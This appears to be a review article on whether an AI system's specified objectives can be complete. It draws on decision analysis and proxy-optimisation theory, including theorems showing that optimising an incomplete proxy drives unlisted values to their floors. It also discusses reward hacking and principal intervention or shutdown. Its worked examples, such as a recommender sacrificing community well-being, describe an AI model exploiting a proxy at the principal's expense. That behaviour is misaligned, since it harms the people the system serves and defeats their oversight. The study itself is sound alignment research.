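# Whether an AI system can know that its list of objectives is complete

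## What a complete list of objectives would be

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for someone needs a description of what that person wants. If the description leaves out something the person cares about, the system can follow it to the letter and still do the wrong thing. Whether a system could ever know that nothing is missing is a question for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make such systems do what people intend. The worry is older than the field. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose when they have several aims, were already writing in the 1970s about what makes a good set of aims. Software engineers have a similar worry about the documents that specify what a program must do. In *Are my requirements complete?*, Meyer (2019) builds a tutorial on a publication more than forty years old, which he considers a classic and which practitioners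 hardly know.

### Terms and an example

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book her a trip to a conference. The assistant compares flight and hotel packages by price, arrival time and hotel rating. The traveller has a bad knee that makes stairs painful, but she never mentioned step-free access.

The traveller here is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf the system acts. An *objective* is something the principal wants to achieve, preserve or avoid. The *specification* consists of the objectives as the system received them. It may be a list, a written document or a *reward function*, which is a rule that gives each state or course of action a number for the system to maximise. An *attribute* is an aspect of the world that an objective can refer to, such as price or the number of steps at a hotel door. Robotics papers call it a feature. Decision analysts use the word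 "attribute" more narrowly. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) uses it to mean the scale that measures how far someone has achieved an objective.

The assistant optimises a score on three attributes in place of everything the traveller cares about. This score is its *proxy objective*. Step-free access is an *omission* because it matters to her but is absent from the specification.

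A little arithmetic shows what the omission does. Decision analysts often write a person's preferences as a weighted sum:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ turns the level of one attribute into a number between 0 and 1, and each constant kᵢ sets how much that attribute counts. According to Keeney's survey, when there are three or more attributes, two conditions are enough to rule out every form except this sum and a related multiplicative form. The sum applies when the constants add up to one. The first condition is that trade-offs between a chosen attribute and any other do not depend on the levels of the rest. The second is that preferences among gambles on the chosen attribute do not depend on the levels of the others.

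Suppose the assistant gives price a constant of 0.5, arrival time 0.3 and hotel rating 0.2. Package A scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on these attributes, for a total of 0.73. Package B scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, for a total of 0.65, so the assistant books A. But the hotel in A has a flight of steps and no lift, while the hotel in B is step-free. If step-free access is added as a fourth attribute with constant w, scored 0 for A and 1 for B, and the other constants shrink in proportion, A gets 0.73(1 − w) and B gets 0.65(1 − w) + w. B wins once w passes about 0.074, so the booking could be wrong even if she didn't care very much about her knee. Omissions can do more harm in graver settings, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists poorly specified objectives among the things that can make a machine dangerous without malice.

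### Complete for whom, where, and in how much detail

A list of objectives is *complete* if it omits nothing, which makes sense only relative to a stated principal, range of situations and level of detail. One way to make this precise is to compare two options within that range that do equally well on every listed objective. If the principal, knowing all the facts about both, would still prefer one by a margin large enough to matter, the list is missing an objective. If the range contains no such pair, the list is complete by that standard.

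Suppose two travel packages have the same price, arrival time and hotel quality, but one hotel has steps at the door. A traveller with a bad knee prefers the hotel without steps, while her colleague doesn't mind either way. A list containing only price, arrival time and hotel quality is incomplete for her but may well be complete for him, so the list alone isn't enough to determine whether it is complete.

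When the principal is a group, someone has to decide who belongs to it. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, summarised discussions among analysts in Austria about where to put nuclear facilities. Their measure of individual radiation exposure covered only people exposed involuntarily, which excluded the plant's own workers. It also set aside health effects from other sources, such as air pollution. Such a list might satisfy a planner who answers to the neighbours but have an obvious omission for someone who works at the plant. Voting can also exclude objectives that matter to some of the group. In *Early Access to Medicines*, a study of drug funding decisions in Catalonia, a criterion entered the framework only if more than half of the panellists voted for it, a rule that can exclude a consideration that matters greatly to two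 members of a panel.

Whether a list is complete depends on the range of situations as much as on the principal. Keeney describes an experiment in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it would be to land under various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel left at touchdown. Wind and nearby aircraft also affect safety, but the researchers held all other relevant factors at a standard level. They then had each pilot choose between the outcomes in forty pairs, compared the choices with those that the pilot's three-attribute function implied, and found the results satisfactory. That is decent evidence that the function captured how pilots weigh ceiling, visibility and fuel, but it is no evidence about a crosswind, since the wind never changed. Similarly, the traveller's list has no omission as long as every hotel on offer has a lift and a level entrance,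 but it would have one in a town of old guesthouses.

The level of detail determines how small a difference still counts (she may faintly prefer blue curtains) and how broadly an objective may be phrased. It is hard to say how broad is too broad. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) had business students write down their objectives in choosing a school and then match them against a longer master list, where one very general entry could match several items. Under that rule, "a comfortable stay" would probably cover the knee, and "a good trip" would cover everything, but "a good trip" gives the assistant no basis for comparing hotels. A vague list is easy to make complete, but someone still has to work out what its words require.

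### Keeney and Raiffa's requirements

Decision analysts took up this problem as part of a larger one, which was what makes a set of attributes fit for use. The classic answer is that of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose textbook first circulated in manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). They ask that the set be:

- *complete*, so that it covers every important aspect of the decision;
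- *operational*, so that people can actually use it (the assistant must be able to find out whether a hotel has steps, and the traveller must understand what the entry means);
- *decomposable*, so that one can judge the parts separately, as the weighted sum above does;
- *non-redundant*, so that nothing counts twice, as it would if the list held both the nightly rate and the total hotel bill;
- *minimal*, so that the set is as small as possible.

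Later guidance keeps most of this. DOE's *Guideline 1.2*, part of a US Department of Energy standard, calls for comprehensiveness, so that nobody ignores an important point of view, and for objectives that do not overlap, to prevent double counting. *From efficacy to equity*, a review of the criteria behind healthcare decisions, lists completeness, lack of redundancy, mutual independence, operationalizability and clustering. The Catalan study uses completeness, non-redundancy, non-overlap and preferential independence. Neither health study lists minimality, but the preference for a short list persists in practice. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Tree of Attributes*, for example, advises against redundant or inessential attributes.

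Completeness and minimality conflict, because every attribute added to the weighted sum requires another function uᵢ and another constant kᵢ, and the principal has to answer the questions that establish them. Baecher's notes contain an example of this conflict. He lists four dimensions of an accident during nuclear transport: cost, radiation risk, political impact, and disruption of public services and the economy. One of his two options was to treat disruption as an economic cost and perhaps drop the political aspect as too unimportant, which would leave one dimension fewer to assess. A few pages later he insists that an analysis must consider all important impacts, since otherwise no decision-maker would use it, and that it must therefore include political risk. These passages don't outright contradict each other, because what an analysis must include depends on what counts as important.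 But someone has to judge an objective's importance before cutting it, and nobody can judge an objective that nobody has thought of.

A short list often does limited damage when people make the decision. *Can reflective multicriteria be the new paradigm for healthcare decision-making?* argues against very small sets of criteria partly because people will consider many other criteria anyway as they deliberate. Similarly, a human travel agent who saw the traveller limp might think of the stairs. A system that maximises a fixed reward function considers nothing outside that function, so whatever the function omits affects its choice only by accident. Keeping the list short therefore seems riskier for a machine than for a committee.

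A minimal list also has a more technical sense, in which an analyst infers the list from a person's choices. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) calls a set of criteria "supporting" if it can account for the preferences a person has stated, and looks for the simplest such set. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) works through an example. Its method checks, for each subset of the criteria, whether the inequalities that the person's ranking imposes contradict one another. Criterion 1 alone fails this check. Criteria 1 and 3 together reproduce the whole ranking, and no other minimal subset does, so the minimal list omits criterion 2.

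This notion of sufficiency is sound, but it covers only the choices on record. If the traveller's last ten hotels all happened to have lifts, then price, arrival time and rating might reproduce every choice she made, and step-free access would look redundant. The record also cannot rule out further criteria. As the 2025 paper notes, any set that contains a supporting set is itself supporting, so a list that included step-free access would fit her ten bookings just as well.

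### Faults that are not omissions

A specification can list every objective and still lead a system astray. The most common case is probably a *wrong weight*. Suppose the assistant gives price a weight of 0.5 when the traveller, whose employer pays, would give it 0.1. Price is on the list, so changing its weight and rescaling the others fixes the error. No change of weights can correct for an omitted attribute such as the steps, because two packages with equal scores on the three listed attributes get equal totals whatever the weights are.

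A *bad measure* is harder to tell from an omission. The objective is on the list, but the attribute used to measure it tracks it poorly. Baecher's example is judging success in protecting public health by pollutant concentration, which is easy to measure and correlates with illness but is not itself illness. For the traveller, "a good hotel" might mean a quiet one, while hotels with swimming pools get higher ratings. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) proposes that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and a hotel rating is not a direct measure of quiet. An assistant that receives only scores sees two hotels with the same rating and a traveller who prefers one of them, which is also what it would see if an objective were missing. To tell which fault it has, it would need to know what the rating was supposed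 to measure.

A specification contains a *contradiction* when no option can satisfy everything it demands. For most destinations, "arrive by nine on Monday" and "do not leave home before noon on Monday" contradict each other. Ordinary conflict between objectives is different. Keeney regards it as inevitable, because once the plainly inferior options are gone, getting more of one good thing can mean getting less of another. For example, a cheaper room may be a worse one. Weights are meant for such trade-offs, but they cannot make an option satisfy contradictory demands.

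Finally, the system may *ignore a stated limit*. If the traveller wrote "no more than one change of planes" and the assistant booked a trip with two, adding objectives to her list would not help, because the relevant one was already there.

### Completeness of preferences and completeness in logic

A complete list of objectives is different from a complete ranking. In the theory of choice, completeness is an axiom about rankings. *Group Decisions in Biodiversity Conservation* states it in the usual way: of any two alternatives, one is at least as preferred as the other. The assistant meets this condition because its reward function gives every package a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Its ranking of hotels is therefore complete in this sense even though its objectives leave out the knee. Conversely, a traveller might list everything she cares about and still be unable to say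 whether she would rather have a cheap noisy room or an expensive quiet one.

Logicians call a theory complete when every sentence in its language can be proved or disproved from it. They call a proof system complete when every sentence that is true under all interpretations can be proved in it. Both definitions assume a fixed language. But a missing objective may concern something the specification has no word for, so Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which are about formal theories containing some arithmetic, do not decide whether a list of objectives has a gap.

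### Ends, means and unfinished lists

The traveller wants step-free access only so that her knee won't hurt. Bond and colleagues call an objective *fundamental* when it is an end in itself for the decision at hand, and a *means* objective when it helps to achieve others. The same objective can be fundamental for one person and a means for another. Some students want to increase their knowledge only because it may raise their salary, while others enjoy knowing things. For that reason, Bond and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds in their experiments.

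The distinction between means and ends matters for an AI system because knowledge of the world can fill in a missing means but generally not a missing end. If the specification had said "avoid knee pain", an assistant that knew what stairs do to a bad knee could have worked out the need for a lift. Without that objective, no quantity of facts about hotels would imply that this traveller minds stairs. Lists of ends also seem likely to stay accurate for longer than lists of means. If the organisers move the opening session, "arrive by nine" is out of date, but "be there for the opening" still applies. Baecher observed that national standards for radiation exposure had changed as people learned what radiation does, and doubted that anyone's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much. That is one analyst's impression, though a plausible one.

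Some objectives are *open-ended*, meaning that nobody has fixed their number or content in advance. A list of them can be complete only as of a certain date, and it might never be finished. The discussion so far has assumed a finite list with settled contents. The nuclear planners may have sensed this problem, since one of their eight objectives was flexibility in facilitating future options, scored on a purely subjective scale. That objective can be read as a placeholder for purposes that nobody could yet name.

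Suppose the colleague who likes stairs uses the same assistant, and price, arrival time and rating really are all he cares about. His list is complete, but the assistant has the same three attributes it had for the woman with the bad knee, and may have no way to tell the two cases apart. It may not need to, if every hotel in town has a lift or if either person can cancel for free after seeing the lobby. Whether a list is complete, whether the system could know that it is, and whether the system needs to know are three separate questions.

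## What a missing objective can cost

Whether an assistant needs to know that its list is complete depends on how much harm a missing objective would do. The assistant that booked the hotel with steps chose among existing packages, and its score ignored stairs. But lifts cost money to install and run, so hotels without one can charge less. The harder an assistant searches for low prices, the more of these hotels it will find, and the more likely the traveller is to have to climb stairs.

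Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this kind of effect mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a system that optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough leaves its principal arbitrarily badly off.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the principal values. Her *utility* U(s) measures how good the state is for her. U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any one of them is better if the others stay the same.

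The system receives a proxy Ũ that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this because engineering and cognitive limits make it impractical to list every attribute. The set-up resembles the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions she can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same comparison.

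A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits the system to states that don't use too much. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so the attributes can't all keep rising forever. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible level, bᵢ. Starting from a state s⁽⁰⁾, the system moves the world gradually through feasible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. The principal knows nothing else about the route the system takes.

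By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point s*, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor, s*ₖ = bₖ. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does mention. This would raise the proxy score, so the state would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the end state may still be optimal. The principal may lose very little if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is acceptable to her, or if she cares little about that attribute.

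### A recommender with floors of zero

The paper's example is a service that ranks posts for its users. Its designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and her utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so her proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

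This example assumes that every floor is zero. In the best possible state, all four attributes are 5, since 4 × 5² = 100, and the total is 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each √50, or about 7.07, and the other two attributes are zero. The total is then about 14.1, so the two omissions reduce the designer's total by almost 6. The total would be 17.3 if one attribute were omitted and 10 if three were.

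Whether the designer ends up worse off than she began depends on where the service starts and how far the system pushes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a service that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, so let those two start at 6 and revenue and engagement at 2, for a total of 16. The squares add up to only 80, so the system can use the slack to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, any further gain in revenue or engagement reduces diversity or well-being. If the system takes from both evenly, the total reaches 20 when all four stand at 5, and then it falls. It is back at 16 when revenue and engagement are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1. By then the proxy has reached 14.0 out of a possible 14.14, so the designer is worse off than at the start only in the last one or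 two per cent of the proxy's rise. If the service had started at 2 on every attribute, for a total of 8, she would have ended up much better off.

### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example the designer can lose only so much. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as anyone cares to name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if every path that takes the proxy to its upper limit also takes utility to u or below. The theorem links two statements, each of which implies the other:

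- The set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a level B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

The set here contains the states that resources allow and that the principal rates at u or better. Such a set is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and fits inside a box of finite size. If it is compact, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that resources don't allow or one that the principal would rate below u. This condition doesn't involve the floors, which appear only in the second statement.

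*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosopher's study of when maximising a proxy does harm, includes a case that fails the test. Two attributes, x and y, are limited by x + y ≤ 5, and utility is x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the exchange always raises utility. Maximising a proxy that includes only y therefore does no harm, whatever the minimum values of x and y are.

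The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system lowers an unmentioned attribute slightly, if the floor permits, and uses the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. Its proxy score is then higher than at any feasible state worth at least u. A system that keeps pushing the proxy towards its limit must therefore eventually reach states worth less than u and stay there.

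For the converse, suppose that the set is not compact for some u. Then some attribute can be arbitrarily high or arbitrarily low in states worth at least u. If it can be arbitrarily high, a proxy that includes only that attribute can increase without limit while the system keeps returning to states worth u. If it can be arbitrarily low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a proxy with the same behavior from the remaining attributes.

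"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the recommender as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but this is only partly right. C is not strictly increasing below zero, because squares grow again there, so lowering well-being from 0 to −5 would consume resources instead of freeing them. No state within that constraint has a total below −20, and the proxy's best state stays the same even if the floors are far below zero.

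A different constraint brings out the unlimited loss. Keep four attributes, with utility as their sum and a proxy that mentions the first two, but let the exponentials add up to at most 4:

e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄ ≤ 4

All four attributes start at zero. This state uses the whole budget and has the highest available utility, 0. The compactness condition holds because no attribute can exceed ln 4 (about 1.39), so a state with a total of at least u cannot have any attribute below about u − 4.16.

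Now let the system push the two unmentioned attributes down to −5. Their exponentials shrink from a combined 2 to about 0.013, and the mentioned attributes can rise to about 0.69 each. The proxy has gained about 1.4, and true utility is near −8.6. Other floors give other results:

| Floor on the unmentioned attributes | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
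| −2 | 1.25 | −2.75 |
| −5 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 1.39 | −18.61 |

The proxy score hardly changes after the first few steps and can never exceed 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), but the principal's loss keeps growing. Between −5 and −10, the proxy score rises by less than 0.01 and she loses almost 10. A system that optimises without limit continues anyway, because any gain in the proxy score counts as an improvement. It stops only at the floor, so the floor determines the size of the loss.

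A bad hotel booking can spoil the traveller's trip and hurt a knee, but it can't do much worse than that. A system that controls a town's water supply could do much more harm if its list were missing an objective.

### Worse than what?

Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail, and that in one way it is too weak. Suppose two attributes, x and y, cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, but the proxy mentions only x. Compactness holds, and the system ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started at 3 and 3, but rises slightly for someone who started at 2 and 2. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us," since y cannot fall below zero.

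In another way, the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than some number u, then every feasible state is worth at least u. Once the floors on the attributes are ignored, the attributes can fall without limit, so the set of these states isn't compact. But a lower bound on utility doesn't make a proxy any better. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1, which breaks compactness, and the proxy still drives the system into the same corner.

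He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that the proxy never leads to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, a system that finishes optimising leaves the principal worse off than if it had done nothing.

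Actual Balance seems closer to what people worry about, though harm can occur without it. In the recommender that starts at 16, the condition fails because a state with no community well-being can still be worth 17.3, and so can a state with no diversity. The designer still ends at 14.1, because the system gives up both. Neth's condition is practical in that an analyst could ask the principal whether she now has something she would not give up entirely for anything this system could bring her, though her answer would cover only the things she thinks of.

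### How much depends on the premises

The proofs rely on *scarcity*. The system lowers an unmentioned attribute because doing so frees resources. In the recommender's first phase there was slack, so the system didn't need to change diversity or well-being. If the traveller's employer paid any price and every hotel had a lift, her assistant would gain nothing by making her use stairs. Scarcity is still a reasonable assumption for most things people care about, since money, time and attention are limited.

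They also assume *unlimited optimisation* of a single fixed proxy. As Neth points out, the results describe the long run and don't show how soon the trouble starts. An assistant that compares fifty packages and books one is optimising far less than the results assume. But the trouble may not require unlimited optimisation. Neth cites Gao and colleagues, who saw a similar rise and fall in a more realistic setting, where they trained systems against a simplified reward model.

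A less obvious premise is that attributes can move independently. In the model, lowering any attribute of a feasible state, down to its minimum, gives another feasible state. Real attributes often rise together. Suppose that in the recommender, well-being always equals the quality of engagement, perhaps because meaningful conversations make users happier. The proxy still includes only revenue and engagement, but the system can no longer raise engagement without raising well-being. It ends with revenue at about 8.2, engagement and well-being at 4.1 each, and diversity at zero, for a total of 16.3 instead of 14.1. An omitted objective that is tied to a listed one is thus partly protected, but only while the tie holds. A system could break the tie by finding a way to raise engagement without making users happier.

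Finally, the theorems assume that the principal's utility function never changes, although people do come to value new things. None of these premises is absurd, but they hold to very different degrees for a booking assistant and a system with wide powers. The theorems alone are therefore not enough to establish that a given omission is serious.

### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, and both work within the model. One is to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. The proxy is then the principal's utility function with those levels filled in: Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾), where J stands for the mentioned attributes and K for the rest. By Proposition 2, the proxy and the utility are equal at every state the system can now reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The recommender that started at 16 would use up its slack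 and stop at 19.5. In the exponential case the system would correctly stay where it started, because the principal already has the best state available.

It is unclear how a system could hold fixed something that it cannot name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Neth notes that people use proxies because some attributes are hard or impossible to measure.

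One approach is to limit how much a system changes the world overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise a system by how much the world with it is likely to differ from the world without it. This can catch effects that nobody listed, if the description of the world includes them. If the hotel records have no field for steps, replacing a step-free hotel with one that has a staircase may not count as a change. A strict penalty would also rule out a lot of useful work, since almost anything a system does changes something.

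Another way to satisfy unstated preferences is to repeat what has already worked. An assistant that rebooks the hotel where a traveller stayed happily last year keeps the level entrance, the quiet corridor and whatever else she liked, without needing a word for any of them. The lift may have broken down since, and the assistant misses out on any better hotel, but copying works quite well for preferences that people can recognise but not describe.

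### Changing the proxy along the way

The other remedy is to let the principal intervene at regular intervals. Each time, she reviews what has happened so far and keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the system off.

Intervention alone guarantees nothing, because a badly behaved system could destroy a huge amount of some unmentioned attribute between two checks for a tiny gain in the proxy. Proposition 3 is that the principal's safest policy against the worst possible system is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), describes as one that does not purposelessly lower unmentioned attributes. It may still take from them, but it puts everything it takes into the attributes on the list.

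The principal then needs to choose the right list of attributes for the current state. The *sensitivity* of attribute i is (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility she gains per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender it is 1/(2sᵢ), so an attribute at 2 has a sensitivity of 0.25 and an attribute at 6 has a sensitivity of about 0.08. By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then near the starting state every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises utility, because it shifts resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more.

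As those attributes rise, their sensitivities can fall. By Proposition 4, the principal can keep improving her position by updating the list at each check, as long as the system keeps the world within the safe neighbourhood between checks. The guarantee lapses when ties in sensitivity leave no strict top J. In the recommender, that happens when all four attributes stand at 5, which is also the best state. A fixed proxy would have continued past that point until the listed attributes reached 7.07 and the others fell to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. If each new proxy mentions the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed, the system converges on the best state (Proposition 5).

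These results assume some mathematical regularity, including compactness, a concave U and a convex C. More seriously, they assume that the principal already knows the complete list of L attributes, since she has to compare them all to find the most sensitive ones. The model therefore describes someone who knows what she values but can pass on only part of it at a time. It doesn't cover someone who has never thought of step-free access, which is the harder case for the question of completeness.

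Neth suggests a less demanding version, which he calls "chill optimization". Without needing a list of objectives, the principal builds the best proxy she can, watches whether things seem to be getting better or worse overall, and stops the system when they get worse. The method doesn't guarantee any improvement, since things may get worse from the first step, and it assumes that she can switch the system off. It also depends on the harm showing up in time, which it doesn't in the example of the traveller, who discovers the staircase only when she arrives with her suitcase.

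### Is an incomplete list unsafe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) sets a very high standard for a safe proxy. It calls a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite ways. Hardly any proxy meets this standard, and the traveller's assistant fails it because it scores package A above package B when she would rather have B. The paper acknowledges that its definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation.

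Sienicki and Sienicki argue that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available, so an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. They call a specification defective when at least one of its highest-scoring policies is unacceptable by the human standard. Two scoring rules can differ everywhere and still select the same policy, for instance when one is twice the other. Even a defective specification may do no damage if permissions or other safeguards block the bad policy.

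They also show that if the specified score and the true value differ by at most ε for every policy the system could choose, the policy with the best score falls short of the truly best one by at most 2ε. The score can be up to ε too low for the best policy and up to ε too high for the chosen one, so the loss can't exceed the sum of the two errors. If nothing missing from the traveller's list could change the value of any available package by more than 0.02, the package her assistant chose would be at most 0.04 worse than the best one.

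This fits with the theorems better than it may seem to. In the exponential case, the proxy and true utility differ by exactly the sum of the two unmentioned attributes, and that difference has no bound unless something keeps those attributes from falling. The higher the floor on those attributes, the smaller ε is. The word "every" is demanding, though, because an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. Someone who cannot name the omission can't measure ε directly, and would have to bound it by restricting what the system may do.

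Wrong weights can do as much harm as omissions. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. They proved that, when the possible states are bounded, some such proxy is certain to drive true value down to a level η or below exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less. The frontier is where raising one attribute means lowering another. Their example is a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and have not estimated how likely training is to produce one.

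Wrong weights can do more harm than missing attributes. When the recommender has all four attributes listed but counts ad revenue ten times as much as each of the others, it ends at a total of 12.8, compared with 14.1 when two attributes are missing and the weights are right. In the exponential case, however, even a poor weight helps a great deal. If the proxy includes the two neglected attributes at only a tenth of their proper weight, the system stops lowering them at about −1.7, and utility ends near −2.2 however low the floors are. With the same attributes missing and floors at −10, utility ended at −18.6. So when floors are low, it is probably worth listing an objective even if nobody knows how much it should count.

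Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, start from the opposite presumption to Sienicki and Sienicki. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They argue that developers can never fully specify what they want, and that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the objective they did specify. The effect of strong optimisation then depends on the gap between the proxy score and the true goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap, a very high score is mostly a sign of real quality, and optimisation remains useful. If extreme gaps are more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further optimisation becomes useless or, in the worst case, harmful.

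Nobody can write down the true goal, so there is no way to measure how common extreme gaps are or to find in advance the point where further optimisation does harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. Cross and colleagues also favour limits and mention *quantilizers*, which pick an action from the top few per cent instead of always taking the best.

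Maier and colleagues' mathematics covers particular families of probability distributions, and their claim that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose systems is a judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki's case-by-case approach seems sufficient for a booking assistant with a short menu and free cancellation. That approach is harder to apply to a system that can take actions nobody has listed, and a limit seems a sensible precaution for such a system.

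The worked cases give some support for limits, because the last gains in the proxy reduced utility by far the most. If the recommender that started at a utility of 16 stops at 95 per cent of the highest possible proxy score, the designer ends with about 17.9 instead of 14.1. But nobody can be sure that a margin is wide enough if the breaking point can't be located. In the exponential case with very low floors, the same 95 per cent rule leaves utility at about −4.1. The principal in that case started in her best state, so no amount of optimisation was safe.

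## How much people leave out when they state their objectives

Updating a proxy at intervals is a remedy only if the principal knows everything she values, and few people seem to. In a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues, business students left out about half the objectives they later said mattered to them.

### Recalling objectives and recognising them

The paper reports three experiments with the same basic steps. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a *master list* of about thirty possible objectives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and matched these with what they had written. A ticked objective counted as *self-generated* if the participant had matched it to one she had written, and as *recognised* if she had not. Finally, participants ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

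In the first experiment, full-time MBA students imagined choosing a business school, which they had all recently done. In the second, executive MBA students did the same, then ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

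| Decision | Usable responses | Self-generated | Only recognised | Missed their most important objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10% |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 35% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | no ranking |

The average participant recalled fewer than half of the objectives she ticked, even with a week to think. (The difference between the two counts is statistically reliable only in the first experiment, so "about half" is a fairer summary than "more than half".)

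People often left out important objectives. Of the full-time students, 71% failed to write down at least one of their top five, as did 79% of the executives. In the executives' top tens, self-generated objectives had an average rank of 5.1 and recognised ones 5.8, where 1 is the most important. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving self-generated objectives an average of 7.4 and recognised ones 6.8. People tend to recall the objectives that matter more to them, but the tendency is weak.

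The paper also describes Keeney's interviews with twelve executives of Seagate Software, which the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney spent about an hour with each executive, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent them written lists to correct and extend. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. Individual executives had named between 8 and 23 of them and averaged 36%, and only one had mentioned any benefit to society.

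This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the experiments, because the managers approved the combined list as a group and nobody ticked the 39 entries one by one. An executive may also have left out an objective because he considered it someone else's job. But if any one of these people had written the specification for an AI system, it would have left out much of what the others wanted.

### Does a checklist reveal objectives or suggest them?

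People might tick an objective just because it is in front of them. To check for this, Bond and colleagues added two items to the list that the internship students rated about five days after ticking their objectives. The first was a "bogus" objective, mentoring other employees, that no student had written and that had never been on the master list. It averaged 2.9. The second was a "baseline" objective, improving one's communication skills, that only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, about two points below the recognised objectives.

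So the students were not giving high marks to everything, and because the experiments were anonymous, they had little reason to pad their answers. But the bogus item appeared only at the rating stage. Putting a few such items on the master list and counting how many people ticked them would have been a more direct test. The check also would not detect a student who began to care about meeting senior managers because the list mentioned it, since she might well still care five days later.

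For an AI system, that kind of suggestion may not be a fault. If completeness depends on what the principal would prefer once she knows the facts, an objective that she adopts after reading a list, and keeps, belongs in the specification. But a different list might have led her to adopt different objectives. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unknown whether the omissions would have changed anyone's choice.

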